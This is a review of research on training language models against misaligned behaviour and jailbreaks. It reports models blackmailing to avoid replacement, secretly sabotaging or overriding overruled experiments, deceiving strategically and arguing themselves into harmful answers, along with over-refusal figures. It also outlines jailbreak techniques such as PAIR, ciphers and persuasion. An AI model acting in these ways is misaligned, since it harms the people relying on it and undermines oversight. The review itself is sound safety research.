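A model trained on near-copies of a test may learn only how to pass it. The team therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can authorise a response. Claude declines to name a threshold. It suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and limiting immediate automation to low-impact measures that are easy to reverse.

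The pipeline had six steps:

1. The team divided Anthropic's constitution for Claude into smaller sections, so that different prompts could cover different parts.
2. A model generated scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem where a fair amount is at stake.
3. Claude drafted the prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the draft and improved it, for example by removing background that a real user would leave out.
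5. Claude answered the prompt under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

The team then left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. The table puts the results next to those for the test-like data.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
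|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct actions only (30M tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, reasoned responses (30M tokens) | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, reasoned responses (85M tokens) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps (3M tokens) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the prompt revision (step 4) | 2% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewrite (step 6) | 19% |

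(The introduction to the study gives the rate for the full advice data as zero, but it also credits the final rewrite with a 19-fold reduction, which implies about 1%.)

The advice conversations contain no AI with a goal of its own, no threat of replacement and no harmful action for the model to take. Yet they worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like data, a set about 28 times as large. They should have had almost no effect if training had only taught the model to recognise the test's set-up, so something the model learned from advising people carried over to its own conduct as an agent. The small amount of advice data also makes the volume of training an unlikely explanation.

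The model's reasoning also changed. Before training, a model that chose blackmail might call it an ethical grey area and go ahead because a shutdown would stop it pursuing its assigned goal. In one example after the advice training, the model considered five options, rejected blackmail as a violation of its values and accepted that the company was entitled to replace it.

This comparison should be treated with caution because the advice data were closer to the test than their format suggests. The pipeline began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the team, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. Users who want to get around oversight also raise much the same question as an AI that wants to avoid being shut down.

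The answers also differed in quality, because both sets were generated with temporary instructions but only the advice responses then went through the final rewrite. Without that rewrite, the advice data left the rate at 19%, far above the 3% for the test-like data, though the test-like data had about ten times as many tokens. The rewrite therefore accounted for most of the advice data's effect, and test-like responses with the same rewrite might have needed far fewer than 85 million tokens.

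A separate automated audit gives better evidence of generalisation. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger test-like datasets. The commercial models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the test-like scenarios, rarely attempted blackmail but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

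None of these figures measures over-refusal, so we can't tell how much general caution contributed to them. This matters in the power grid example, where the advice to leave the threshold to people who know the grid is defensible, but the engineer asked for a number and didn't get one.

### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic documents such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts to teach Claude its constitution. These taught the constitution's contents better than the same information in question-and-answer form. The researchers suspect that a model learns most of its facts from documents, and that fine-tuning it on unfamiliar answers can teach it that the assistant makes things up.

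They added fictional stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories did not involve blackmail or similar temptations, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations with users. A narrator could describe how the character reached a decision, so the stories could show the reasons along with the action. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misaligned actions by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

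With a large mixture of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the 65% is for blackmail alone in a base model with only a little general chat training, whereas the 22% is an average over three scenarios for a finished model.

Some evidence suggests that the models did more than memorise the text. Those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and attempted blackmail less often. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, with the models that started out better behaved staying ahead. But the models did not fully identify with the character they had learned about. They still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

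### Falling back on pretraining habits

Kutasov and colleagues propose that Claude 4 attempted blackmail because a model falls back on habits from pretraining wherever its safety training has a gap. Pretraining data include a lot of science fiction in which AI systems turn against people. When a prompt describes an unfamiliar situation with a threatened AI and a compromising secret, Claude may treat it as the opening of such a story and continue the plot.

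The team also considered whether later training had caused this behaviour by accidentally rewarding it. If so, misalignment should have grown during that training, but it fell. When they ran a smaller version of Anthropic's alignment training on a smaller model, the misalignment rate fell slightly and soon levelled off, which suggests that more chat training of the same kind would not have closed the gap.

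The most direct evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In versions of a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The situation was otherwise the same, so the good behaviour must have been partly tied to the name. This fits the persona explanation of OpenAI's trait results. But the model still behaved badly fairly often under the name Claude, so a change of character explains only part of the problem.

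The name could also affect whether the model takes the scenario to be a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the 2025 study that introduced these scenarios in full, models misbehaved less when they wrote that they were in a test and more when they wrote that the situation was real. Claude Sonnet 4's pretraining ended before the study came out, so it could not have recognised the scenario from its pretraining data. It could still have been more likely to take a prompt to be a test if the prompt was about Claude than if it was about another AI.

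If expectations about AI characters cause the bad behaviour, training a model on stories about AIs should improve or worsen its behaviour depending on how the AIs in them act. OpenAI tested this in March 2026 in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, using three copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini reasoning model. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well and another on the same number about AIs that choose badly. The third copy skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three in reasoning, mathematics and coding.

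On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good stories did best and the one trained on bad stories did worst, as expected. On most tests less similar to the documents, the difference between the two disappeared. Blackmail was an exception, where the model trained on good stories behaved better. But even the model trained on bad stories did better there than the model trained on neither, which simple imitation of characters can't explain. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehaviour may make the topic more noticeable to a model, however the stories end.

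OpenAI's models had no safety training, whereas Anthropic combined its documents with safety training that drew on the same constitution, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the OpenAI result suggests that uplifting stories are not enough and that the pretraining explanation is incomplete.

### Model spec midtraining

Part of the difficulty is that examples of good behaviour fit more than one reason for it. An assistant that declines to blackmail someone may respect people's privacy, expect to be caught or simply dislike the word "blackmail". These reasons lead to different behaviour in new situations, and the examples alone don't tell the model which one to learn. (The ambiguity here is in the training data, not in the user's prompt.)

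*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, before fine-tuning, trains the model on synthetic documents about its model spec, a text much like Anthropic's constitution.

They first demonstrated the method with cheese preferences. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents about different specs. One spec attributed a set of cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and the other attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed those cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Models trained on the documents without the cheese fine-tuning showed these broader preferences less strongly, so the fine-tuning strengthened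 values that the documents had only partly taught.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agents that discover they may be replaced. The spec for this setting explained why fear of shutdown can distort judgement and why it is risky to reason that the end justifies the means. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools. Combining the documents with fine-tuning reduced misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning with reasoning about the spec but without the documents left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively.

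As with the advice data, the tests were new in format but not in subject, since both the spec and the tests were about self-preservation. The documents' advantage also shrank with more fine-tuning data. With up to 80,000 examples that included a chain of thought, Qwen3 reached almost zero without the documents. In that case, the documents may mainly have reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed, though a test that both methods nearly pass can't show which is better.

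To isolate the value of reasons, Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. Both longer specs reduced misalignment and made the model less likely to reinterpret its own rules to excuse a harmful action, but explanations reduced these excuses more than subrules did. For Qwen2.5, the rate of such excuses was 20% with plain rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

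Khursheed and colleagues found much less benefit from reasons. In their experiment on later training that rewards misconduct, they compared three constitutions: one gave only the rules, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the rules from American interests. The reason made little difference to how readily the models gave harmful answers after that training. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models argued in their reasoning that the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. However, this is a severe test, and the choice of reason is unusual. "Do no harm, because America's lead in AI depends on trust" gives a model less guidance than an explanation of what the harm would do to people.

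In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly such documents fix a model's reasons. They invented a trading world in which the model assigns crews to voyages. They trained some models on documents about a charter of fair rules and others on documents about saving money, then fine-tuned both groups on 8,192 examples in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest. When fairness and cost later conflicted, the largest model (110 billion parameters) followed the charter in 90% of cases if it had been trained on the charter documents. So far, this agrees with the cheese experiment.

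The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew in violation of the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter in only 13% of cases. It still explained and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

The documents also gave limited help with rules that fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Training on the documents raised the largest model's adherence to these clauses from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone following them.

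Baines and colleagues used an artificial task, with a single training run in most conditions. They expect that leading developers have better methods. Their setting also made it easy to switch motives, since choosing the cheapest crew is simpler than applying seven clauses. Still, a commercial model's training data will almost certainly contain some examples that conflict with its constitution, and 2% is a small share.

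### Missing system prompts and unused tools

According to Anthropic, early versions of Claude Opus 4 often obeyed clearly harmful system prompts, even in extreme cases. In simulations where the system prompt cast the model as a shopping assistant for illegal markets and told it not to moralise, it ordered drugs and stolen identity information. In another test, the system prompt set the model up as a medical advice app that sold sham products, and the early versions complied almost every time.

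Anthropic investigated and found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. The rest of the safety training had given the model a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, but that tendency did not extend to requests in the system prompt, and a system prompt could override it completely.

Anthropic did not think the missing dataset was the only cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to its training to fix the problem. Models learn to follow system prompts, which usually carry a company's legitimate instructions, so obedience may also have conflicted with safety here. The final model rarely complied with harmful system prompts. When it did, someone had usually also written part of its reply, often on every turn.

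The missing training examples also affected other tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests for scheming, found more strategic deception in an early version than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic attributes this largely, but not entirely, to the same deference, because most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal at any cost.

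Kutasov and colleagues modified their older safety tasks by adding descriptions of tools, which were never useful for the task, and by varying the system prompts. Most of the older tasks had paired a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt with a short system prompt or none. Some of the new, more elaborate system prompts described a situation where helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable.

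Models trained with these additions improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. The study's introduction calls the reduction in misalignment substantial, but its results section calls the faster improvement "small but significant", which is the safer description. The tools and system prompts changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it does show that superficial variety in training can improve behaviour in situations that look quite different. Even this training consisted of conversations with a human user, though, and the tests again measured how models behave as agents, not how they respond to jailbreak attempts like those in the training tasks.

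### Later agent tests and disguised requests

Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the test, so its score is weak evidence of how it behaves more widely. Models from Opus 4.5 onwards were trained with the broader methods instead, so their scores are more informative.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then searched for new failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory has objected to an experiment and its managers have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while none of the Claude models did so. But several Claude models blocked or altered the experiment without permission and then told the team. Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.7 in 2.

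These models were honest about what they had done but still overrode the people in charge. Teaching a model to take ethical reasons seriously might encourage this, since a model with a strong objection has a reason to act on it. We can't tell from these results whether the teaching has that effect. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they developed the scenario by trying versions on certain models, including Opus 4.5, until they found failures.

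The closest evidence on jailbreaks comes from Khursheed and colleagues, who tested their models before the later training that rewarded misconduct. The original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to only 8% of harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, which left little room for improvement. The models that had learned a constitution gave such answers less often. These included one that had learned only bare rules, so the improvement did not depend on teaching reasons. The same character training did not help in the agent scenarios, where the model with a reason for its rules took harmful actions about as often as the original, and the other two did so somewhat more often.

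## Training models to reason about safety rules before answering

In December 2024, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to use its chain of thought to recall the relevant safety rules and work out what they require before it answers. OpenAI used the method on its o-series reasoning models. Anthropic later trained Claude on responses that included the ethical reasoning in the visible answer.

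Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, attribute jailbreaks and over-refusal to two features of ordinary safety training. The model has to respond at once, however difficult the case. It also never sees the safety rules and has to infer them from examples that people or other models labelled according to those rules. This works badly when a prompt resembles none of the examples.

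### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI started from a safety specification, a written set of rules for how the model should respond. For each category, such as self-harm or illicit behaviour, the rules describe which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse and which it should answer with special care. The detailed rules for one category are 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long, and the rules for all categories together would not fit in the model's context window. Each training prompt therefore came with the full rules for its own category and summaries of the others.

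The training had four steps:

1. A reasoning model that had learned only to be helpful received a prompt together with the rules and an instruction to cite the relevant ones. It wrote a chain of thought and an answer.
2. A judge model, which also had the rules, scored each response several times. OpenAI used the lowest score, because any single reading might overlook a fault, and kept only responses that scored well.
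3. OpenAI deleted the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining chains of thought and answers.
4. In reinforcement learning, the judge scored the model's new answers against the rules. At this stage it did not see the chain of thought, because rewarding the reasoning directly might encourage the model to write deceptive reasoning.

The third step, which researchers call context distillation, is what gets the rules into the model. If s is the specification, x the prompt, T the chain of thought and y the answer, then the training examples come from a model that sees both s and x. The fine-tuning, however, minimises

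−log p_θ(T, y | x)

where s is missing. The chains of thought discuss rules that are no longer in the prompt, so the model has to learn to supply them itself. It mostly did. When a prompt called for a refusal, the chain of thought referred to the right category of rules 75% of the time, compared with 27% for a model without this training.

Guan and colleagues also tried simply putting summaries of all the rules in the system prompt of a model with no safety training. This worked less well than the full method, and often less well than fine-tuning alone. Using safety data in only fine-tuning or only reinforcement learning gave results between those of the full method and no safety training. In these smaller experiments, the full method also increased over-refusal.

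The commercial models did better on that point. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, OpenAI scored each model against the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques for each request. o1 scored 0.88 out of 1 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.37. o1 also answered more harmless requests that sound dangerous (93% compared with 88%). But the two models differ in much more than their safety training. When people reviewed the StrongREJECT answers, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.90 and o1 scored 0.92, so another method can evidently work about as well against these attacks.

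### Attacks and languages left out of training

The best evidence on generalisation comes from an experiment with a version of o1-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI removed all encoded and non-English prompts from its safety data, then tested the model on those kinds of prompt.

| Safety training | Accuracy on encoded requests | Accuracy on jailbreaks in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.44 |
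| English only, nothing encoded | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Full data | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The encoding test used 250 harmful requests, each in several encoded versions, and a model failed on a request if it complied with even one version. The differences between the last two rows are within the margin of error.

Wei and colleagues had used encoded text as an example of a gap caused by mismatched generalisation. In OpenAI's experiment, this gap closed without any encoded examples in the safety data. This is probably because a reasoning model can decode the message in its chain of thought and then respond to it as a plain request of a kind it has trained on. In one published example, o1 decodes a message letter by letter, identifies the user's attempt to trick it and refuses.

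But the experiment had no comparison model trained to refuse the same prompts without reasoning, so we can't tell whether the reasoning caused the transfer or any safety training would have. The model's pretraining and the rest of its later training also included other languages and encodings. The model still failed to refuse almost a third of the jailbreaks in other languages, and that share did not shrink when OpenAI put the non-English safety data back.

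These results are nearly two years old, and newer models have replaced the ones OpenAI tested. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) cites several attacks that exploit a model's reasoning and work even on models with this kind of safety training. Researchers outside OpenAI have since tried the idea on open models, most of them small, with more mixed results.

### Why reasoning might help

Ordinary refusal training may be too easy to satisfy, because a model can learn to say "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" without learning much about how to judge a request. Qi and colleagues found in 2025 that this training mainly changes the first few words of a response, so a prompt that gets the model past those words may meet little further resistance.

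Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety*, asked whether a refusal-trained model is unable to handle unfamiliar attacks, or is able to but usually doesn't. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on harmful requests with short refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. They tested the models on plain harmful requests and on four manipulations absent from the training. They scored each model's most likely answer, and also sampled many answers and scored the safest one.

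They compared these models with models trained with their own method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. GPT-4o wrote the training responses under guidelines to reason in steps, reflect on its progress, score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1 and base the final answer on that score. The researchers then filtered the responses, deleted the guidelines and fine-tuned the models on the remaining data, much as OpenAI had done but without reinforcement learning. The table gives attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter models.

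| Prompts | Refusal training, one answer | Refusal training, safest of 64 | Reasoning training, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak prompts found in the wild | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Ciphers | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Change of tense | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

The sampling test in the middle column shows that the model can give safe answers, but not that it understands why they are right. Wang and colleagues go further and take the result as a sign that the model has the necessary knowledge from pretraining and that refusal training fails to bring it out reliably. Sampling many answers can make this knowledge look more likely than it is, just as many attempts can make an attack look powerful. If a model refuses a given prompt only one time in twenty, at random, the chance of at least one refusal in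 64 answers is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96. The result is still useful because it means that reinforcement learning would have safe answers to reward.

Adding more refusal examples did not reliably help. When the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about six times as many harmful requests, it became more vulnerable to three of the four manipulations and less vulnerable only to the change of tense. The number of harmless examples also rose twelvefold, which may have made the model more likely to comply with any request. A larger model didn't solve the problem either. The refusal-trained model with 70 billion parameters complied with 94.5% of the cipher prompts, perhaps because it was better at reading them.

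To explain the failures, the team borrowed an inequality from the theory of how learning transfers between kinds of data:

error on new attacks ≤ error on training requests + d + λ

Here d measures how differently the model represents the two sets of prompts internally, and λ is an error that training cannot remove. Refusal training made the first term small. But in plots of the network's internal activity, the unfamiliar attacks lay among the harmless requests, which implies a large d. After reasoning training, nearly all of these attacks were clearly separate from the harmless requests. The researchers judged the separation from the plots and did not calculate the bound, so the bound explains their idea more than it tests it.

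How the model uses its reasoning also matters. In a smaller experiment, reasoning in steps reduced the success rate of jailbreak prompts found in the wild only from 31.5% to 30.0%. Adding reflection lowered it to 11.0%, and making the model base its answer on the safety score lowered it to 4.5%. Before that last change, one model gave its own reasoning a safety score of 0.0 and still wrote the harmful answer. On ciphers, by contrast, reasoning in steps alone cut the rate from 50.0% to 2.5%. This fits the idea that reasoning helps with ciphers by turning an unfamiliar prompt into a familiar one.

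Other training methods can also produce such gains. The team compared its method with two that act directly on a model's internal representations, all on the same Llama 3 model. Persuasion succeeded 26% of the time after reasoning training and 2% to 4% of the time after the other two. The main results also measure helpfulness with mathematics, coding and tool use. Those tasks are a poor test of how the model handles harmless requests that sound dangerous, so general caution may account for part of the improvement.

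### Rules, cases and checklists

Developers who train a model to reason about safety have to decide what guidance it should reason from. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that OpenAI's long rules encourage a model to look for a matching rule when it should be judging the situation. In their example, a model that follows a rule against writing cyberattacks would refuse to help an instructor design an exercise in which students attack a simple website that they host themselves. They suggest giving the model brief principles with worked cases, much as courts use statutes alongside precedents.

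The researchers first put each kind of guidance in the prompt without training the models on it. One of the attacks they tested was PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's replies. For an ordinary Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, long rules raised PAIR's success rate from 44% to 78%, and cases raised it to 72%. For Deepthought-8B, a model already trained to reason, the same guidance lowered the rate from 84% to 56% with rules and 48% with cases. A developer can't assume that telling a model to think about safety will make it safer.

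Next, they fine-tuned both models on about 500 examples. These are the attack success rates:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3, PAIR | Llama 3, persuasion | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Plain refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Reasoning with long rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Reasoning with principles and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

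Cases did better than long rules in all four columns, although in one by barely a percentage point. Plain refusals did better than either in three of the four, so they would look best on attack success alone, but they made the models much less helpful with harmless requests. The main benefit of reasoning in this experiment was therefore that the models stayed more useful.

Jin and colleagues' final method, CADA, uses cases with reinforcement learning. The model loses a point for fulfilling a harmful request, gains a point for refusing with reasoning and gets nothing for refusing without reasoning. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the original model. PAIR's success against Llama 3 fell from 44.4% to 20.4%, while the share of harmless requests the model answered rose slightly, from 88.0% to 89.1%. The rise is surprising because CADA trained on 500 harmful requests and gave no reward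 for answering a harmless one. But PAIR still succeeded 76.2% of the time against Deepthought. The researchers didn't try reinforcement learning with the long rules, so they have not shown that cases would beat OpenAI's full method.

Other researchers have used less training data. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 filtered examples in which the model identifies the kind of request, recalls the relevant usage policy and applies it. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on it as a baseline for their own method. PAIR's success rate against the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 80% to 35%, but the model's score on graduate-level science questions also fell, from 66% to 55%. The success rate of one other automated attack against the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 21% to 32%.

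ReSA, a 2026 method, instead has the model write a private draft answer first and then check whether it would be safe to give. This could help with disguised requests, because the harm may be easier to see in the draft than in the prompt.

The reasoning can be short. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training example on four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each dataset had 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests placed in known jailbreak templates, and 100 responses to harmless requests. The figures below are averages over the four models.

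| Training examples | PAIR success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning | 63.0% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to look for risks | 26.0% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, also told not to reconsider | 13.0% | 7.5% |
| Short reasoning | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Checklist of eight kinds of harm | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Refusals with no reasoning | 38.5% | 4.8% |

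Each model faced 50 harmful questions, so the difference between 13.0% and 13.5% is one successful attack out of 200. Having the model go through a checklist mechanically worked at least as well as long reasoning. Some reasoning still seems to have mattered, because training on plain refusals gave very uneven results. It left the smallest model almost as vulnerable as before. With Qwen3-14B, it cut PAIR's success rate to 2%, but the model's coding score fell from 63.9 to 25.9. These models had previously reasoned before every answer, and training them to skip that step may have caused some of the damage.

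The more resistant models in the table generally also refuse more harmless requests. The true increase in these refusals could be larger, because the 100 harmless training examples and the harmless test questions came from the same collection. When the team left out the harmless examples, the smallest model refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests.

### Models that argue themselves out of refusing

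Training a model to reason can also make it less safe. Yong and Bach tested open models that developers had trained to reason using harmless data on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Before this training, the models fulfilled fewer than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests. Afterward, they fulfilled between 60% and 95%, even though none of the requests had been manipulated.

When asked directly, the models still labelled 95% to 99% of the harmful requests unsafe. But in 20% to 60% of the cases where they gave harmful answers, the chain of thought contained an excuse for doing so. When one model was asked how to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, its chain of thought included the assumption that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. In such cases, the user did not have to invent a false context,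 as the pupil posing as a teacher did, because the model produced one.

The models don't seem to have copied this habit from the reasoning examples they were trained on. One model was trained on only 1,000 examples, and the researchers found none of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user", in them. However, the test limited the chain of thought to 500 tokens, which may have been too few for some models to reconsider.

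To find out whether the excuses affected the answer or only accompanied it, Yong and Bach measured one model's internal signals for compliance and for the harmfulness of the request in 102 cases. After an excuse, the compliance signal rose by 3.1 on their scale and the harm signal fell by 2.9. Both changes almost disappeared when they had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. When they artificially restored the harm signal after an excuse, the model refused more often.

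This is good evidence that the excuses contribute to the model's compliance. But they can't be the whole explanation, because even before the model had written any reasoning, it was much more inclined to comply than the original model. Many of the harmful answers also followed a chain of thought with no excuse.

Mao and colleagues report a much higher share, using 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a large collection of manipulated requests. Nearly 80% of Qwen3-32B's unsafe answers came after the model had recognised the danger, and for DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%. Much of the difference from Yong and Bach may come from definitions, because Mao and colleagues include cases where the model attaches a warning and answers anyway. These make up 57% of R1's cases. Only 41% involve reinterpreting the user's purpose as harmless. That is about 38% of all R1's unsafe answers (0.937 × 0.41), which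 is well within Yong and Bach's range.

On either count, these models often recognise a harmful request but still help with it. This looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalisation. Training on more examples of harmful requests would mainly improve recognition, but most of these failures occur after the model has recognised the harm.

### Wavering in the training examples

Safety training can also teach a model to waver. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, training on DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning reduced PAIR's success rate only from 76% to 63%, even though a guard model had approved every response. The researchers read the examples and found many in which R1 rejected the harmful request but hesitated over something that looked innocent, such as whether to adopt the character the prompt asked for. The guard model did not flag this hesitation but removed most other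 kinds of faulty reasoning, so filtering raised the share of hesitant examples from 33% to 66%.

The paper's main result is that changing R1's instructions cut PAIR's success rate from 63% to 13%. Removing the hesitation can't be credited with the whole drop, because the new instructions also told R1 to look for risks, to refuse harmful requests immediately whatever the framing, and to begin every refusal with "Sorry". In the table above, instructions to look for risks had by themselves cut the rate to 26%, a drop of 37 percentage points, compared with 50 for the new instructions.

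A separate test on the 7-billion-parameter model, with 250 examples in each version of the training data, comes closer to isolating the effect of hesitation. Removing examples with other kinds of faulty reasoning brought no improvement, but removing the hesitant examples as well reduced attack success from 45% to 21%, a large effect for passages that are harmless in themselves. However, the test covered only one small model, and the remaining examples may have differed in other ways, since only 6.6% of R1's responses were free of every fault.

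Deleting flawed reasoning is not the only option. One of the methods Mao and colleagues propose keeps the model's faulty argument and adds a passage that checks and corrects it. The training then minimises

−Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

over the tokens of the correction and the final answer only. The model reads the faulty argument but doesn't learn to write it. For Qwen3-32B, this reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 35.2% to 8.8%, compared with 16.8% for STAR-1, and cost less of the model's ability in science. But the method drew on 15,000 harmful requests, far more than STAR-1's 1,000 examples, so the correction step may not deserve all the credit.

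### How far the training carries over

Yong and Bach tried to repair one of their models by adding 50 examples from STAR-1 to its 1,000 reasoning examples and retraining from the original model. The 50 examples contained only plain harmful requests, so the safety training included none of the manipulations in the table.

| Test | Without safety examples | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 80.2% | 4.9% |
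| Adaptive attack | 85.4% | 14.3% |
| Change of tense | 88.6% | 16.8% |
| Start of the reply written in advance | 92.1% | 14.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% |

Every rate fell by more than three-quarters. WildJailbreak had the highest remaining rate, but it was only about three percentage points above the rate for the change of tense. The difference was larger for a Llama model, at 24.6% compared with 17.2%. The result for replies written in advance also bears on Qi and colleagues' finding, because supplying different first words should have done more damage if this model's safety had depended mostly on them.

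The 50 examples had a surprisingly large effect, but the model had already refused nearly all the plain requests before the reasoning training. The examples therefore probably didn't teach it to recognise harm from scratch, and may mostly have preserved a tendency it already had. After the training, the model still made excuses in about 37% of its safe responses, but it was less inclined to comply overall. Yong and Bach report no test of whether it also refused harmless requests more often, so general caution remains a plausible explanation for part of the gain.

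Adding more examples of the same kind seems to help little. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 21.4% of the time after training on the full STAR-1 set, compared with 24.6% for the Llama model trained on 50 examples. The researchers conclude that safety reasoning data should include manipulated prompts as well as plain ones. RECAP, a method that trains models using flawed reasoning, had a lower attack success rate than either, at 11.3%.

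Wang and colleagues found a way to extend coverage without more training. PAIR still succeeded 58% of the time against their reasoning-trained model with 70 billion parameters. Most of the successful attacks relied on invented roles or scenarios, so the researchers wrote a new guideline about them and placed it before each prompt. The success rate fell to 4%. The same guideline lowered the rate for the refusal-trained model only from 94% to 84%, so reasoning training had evidently made the model much better at applying a rule it had never trained on. But the researchers had to see the attacks before they could write the rule, and they tested it on the same kind of attack.

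The training generalizes best to manipulations that change only the form of a request, such as a cipher, because the model can decode the request and then judge it. Persuasion and invented roles are harder because they add a reason to help, and the model has to decide how much weight to give it. Zhang and colleagues' instruction to refuse under any framing removes that decision, but a model that applied it too readily would also refuse the instructor whose students are attacking their own website.

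## Telling harmful from harmless when a request is ambiguous

An instructor preparing a hacking exercise and a criminal planning a break-in can send a model almost the same message. A model that refuses whatever sounds dangerous fails the instructor, but one that always assumes good intent helps the criminal. Several of the methods described so far, including OpenAI's trait rewards, led models to refuse more often. Some of these models may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while others may only have become more likely to refuse both.

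### Two errors and a threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, offers a way to measure a model's judgement separately from its caution. Suppose a model gives every request an internal score for how harmful it seems, and refuses when the score passes a threshold. It can then err by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, or one minus the attack success rate. The false positive rate (FPR), or over-refusal rate, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

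If the scores of harmful and harmless requests each follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and z(0.2) ≈ −0.84. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same.

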